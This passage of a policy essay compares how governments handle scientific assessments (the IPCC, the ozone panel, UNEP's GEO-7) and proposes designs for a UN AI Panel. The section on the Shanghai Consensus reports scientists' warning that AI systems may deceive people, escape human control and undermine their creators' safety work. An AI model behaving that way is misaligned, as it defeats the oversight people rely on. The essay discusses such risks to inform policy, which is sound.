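China has supported the scientist-only assessments at every step, while the United States has moved from taking part to opposing them. A forecast based on the IPCC sessions of 2007 would have been wrong. But supporting the assessments has required little of China, which can nominate experts, vote for them and praise the UN without accepting any particular sentence. The panel's remark about "authoritarian capture" appeared in July 2026 without any known Chinese protest, perhaps because nobody asked China to approve it.

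### Ozone and the Global Environment Outlook

The ozone treaty is a much longer test. The Scientific Assessment Panel of the 1987 Montreal Protocol has reported every few years since 1989. Governments set its terms of reference, but its authors decide the wording of the summary. The findings supported several rounds of tighter controls, and every UN member has joined the treaty.

The panel has also faced an awkward finding about China. Its 2018 assessment reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide since 2010. Emissions from eastern Asia had increased, but the assessment said nobody had identified the country or countries responsible for the global rise. This wording is as vague as anything governments have negotiated at the IPCC, but it was vague because evidence was lacking. In 2019, scientists led by Matthew Rigby traced at least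 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell sharply.

China did not need to fight over the ozone summary, partly because governments had already settled who should pay. In 1990 they created a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and China joined the ozone treaty the next year. The dispute over responsibility had moved to a negotiation that, unlike an assessment, could offer something in return for cuts. AI has no comparable treaty or fund, however, and ozone was an easier case because the chemicals had few producers and substitutes were available.

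The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took the opposite approach with the seventh edition of its Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7). Governments met in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October 2025 to approve the report's summary line by line, but failed to agree on it. eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an AFP story, reports that this was the first such failure since the series began in 1997. According to minutes AFP had seen, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies.

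e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which relays American and British newspaper reports, adds Russia and Iran to the objectors. None of these accounts names China. China had helped to fund the report, according to UNEP, and the Chinese scientist Ying Wang was one of its co-chairs. That does not prove that China accepted every line, since AFP did not name all the countries that objected.

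The American delegation was absent for nearly the whole meeting. Robert Watson, another co-chair, said in a BBC report reposted by the Nigerian station Kapital FM that the United States joined by teleconference at the very end to state that it could not agree with most of the report. The United States could likewise skip the negotiations over an AI summary and still withhold its consent at the end, so an American boycott would not guarantee an easier session.

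IPCC authors usually accept a vaguer sentence or a deletion to save the rest. At the Nairobi meeting, the scientists refused to change their findings, and the governments did not give way either. UNEP still published the full report of more than 1,200 pages in December, with an executive summary that governments had not approved, which in effect made it a scientist-only assessment.

The dispute continued at the UN Environment Assembly that month. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on how to mention GEO-7 in the decision on UNEP's strategy and left it out. Their ministerial declaration did welcome GEO-7's launch.

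Much the same thing happened to a report that governments had approved. At the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, the United States and three oil exporters refused to "welcome" the 1.5°C report and wanted to "note" it instead. China was not one of the four. The conference finally welcomed the report's "timely completion". In both cases governments could agree to welcome a report's existence but not its contents.

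Approval therefore did not prevent a second dispute over the 1.5°C report. But other governments could point out that the four had accepted the text two months earlier and could not plausibly call it somebody else's opinion. Nobody can tell the American government that it accepted GEO-7 or the UN AI Panel's reports.

But governments sometimes use findings they have not approved. Hughes describes the "Bali Box", a set of figures for dividing emissions cuts between developed and developing countries, which appeared in a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 mitigation report. The figures shaped the discussion at the climate conference in Bali that December, although governments ultimately rejected the approach.

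### What scientists can sign

Scientists can also issue a joint statement without governments. In July 2025, Chinese and Western experts met in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. According to Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the resulting "Shanghai Consensus", the other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed.

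The group warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape human control, and that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. It called for verifiable global red lines for AI, safety assurances from developers, and research on AI that is safe by design. A government that signed such a text would have to explain how inspectors could check its own companies, but Fu Ying could sign because she no longer speaks for the ministry.

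The agreement is also less impressive than it looks. An expert who disagrees with such a statement does not sign it, while an IPCC session has to deal with every country that attends. The main demands concern what AI systems and their developers should do. They do not cover export controls or who should pay for access to computing power, the issues on which the governments disagree most.

No government is known to have adopted the red lines. The action plan released in Shanghai the same week proposed shared platforms for safety testing and a framework for exchanging information about threats, which overlaps with the scientists' concerns. But the plan came from the conference, not the central government, and did not specify who would carry it out. Hinton also met Chen Jining, a member of China's Politburo, and a vice minister of science. Official accounts of the meetings mention safety only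 in general terms.

Chinese authorities have since taken the danger of deceptive AI more seriously in official documents such as TC260's 2026 framework. The scientists may have contributed to this, but the incidents of 2026 would probably have had the same effect on their own. In September 2026, fourteen months after Shanghai, Bengio was still asking the Security Council for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, but that is closer to the shared incident-reporting system Bengio also requested than to red lines.

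### Comments, dissent and key messages

Oweke argues that an assessment must balance legitimacy with independence. Governments see a panel as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, but its science is credible only if its members can publish findings governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages that credibility, while complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to policy. Oweke cites climate and biodiversity as fields where such a balance has helped governments to act.

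The argument is right about the danger of isolation, as the reception in Geneva suggests. But it can imply that governments make a report legitimate by taking part. In Nairobi they took part and left the report worse off than if UNEP had never asked them, because news coverage focused on the failure. The ozone panel has kept its legitimacy without government approval, mainly because governments use its findings in a treaty they want to keep.

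There are at least three ways to involve governments without giving them a veto over every line. They could comment on drafts, as nominees do for the International AI Safety Report. They could record their dissent alongside a text they cannot change. Or they could approve only a few key messages and leave the rest to the authors. Two past disputes show how these designs would differ.

| Design | "Very high confidence" in Brussels, 2007 | The GEO-7 summary, 2025 | What governments commit to |
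|---|---|---|---|
| Comments without a veto | Stays, with a written reply to China | Published | Nothing |
| Recorded dissent | Stays, with China and Saudi Arabia on record | Published, with the objectors on record | The text, apart from their stated objections |
| Approval of key messages only | Probably lost, as part of a main finding | Probably still blocked over fossil fuels | A few sentences |

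Comments take the least effort and would suit quick briefs like the one on OpenAI. Governments can also use them to correct mistakes, as China did several times in 2007. Their value depends on the authors taking them seriously, so the panel should publish the comments and its replies. Otherwise, a government whose good argument had no effect could reasonably complain that nobody had listened.

Approving only key messages saves time but protects the findings less than one might expect, because key messages are the sentences governments care about most. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full summary has 300 sentences, each with a 2 percent chance of ending in deadlock. On average, six would fail. If governments instead approve ten key messages, which are more contested, suppose each has a 20 percent chance of deadlock. On average, only two would fail, but both would be main findings.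 If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten survive is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

Recorded dissent would work better than the IPCC's footnotes because it would not depend on a government's fear of being named. The authors would finish the summary, and each government would then have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to accept it or to list the sentences it disputes and explain why. The United States could have rejected most of GEO-7 this way without depriving everyone else of a summary. China would have to decide whether to publicly dispute the UN AI Panel's sentence on authoritarian capture. In an approval session, it could probably get the sentence removed without readers learning it had been there.

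The weakness of this design is that governments might not answer, and silence should not count as acceptance when a small ministry has had 30 days to read a technical report. Some governments would also dissent from anything inconvenient, since doing so would have few consequences for them. A summary with fifteen dissents over its country groups would have been embarrassing in Berlin, but readers would have had the charts and the valid objection that the choice of base year changed what they showed.
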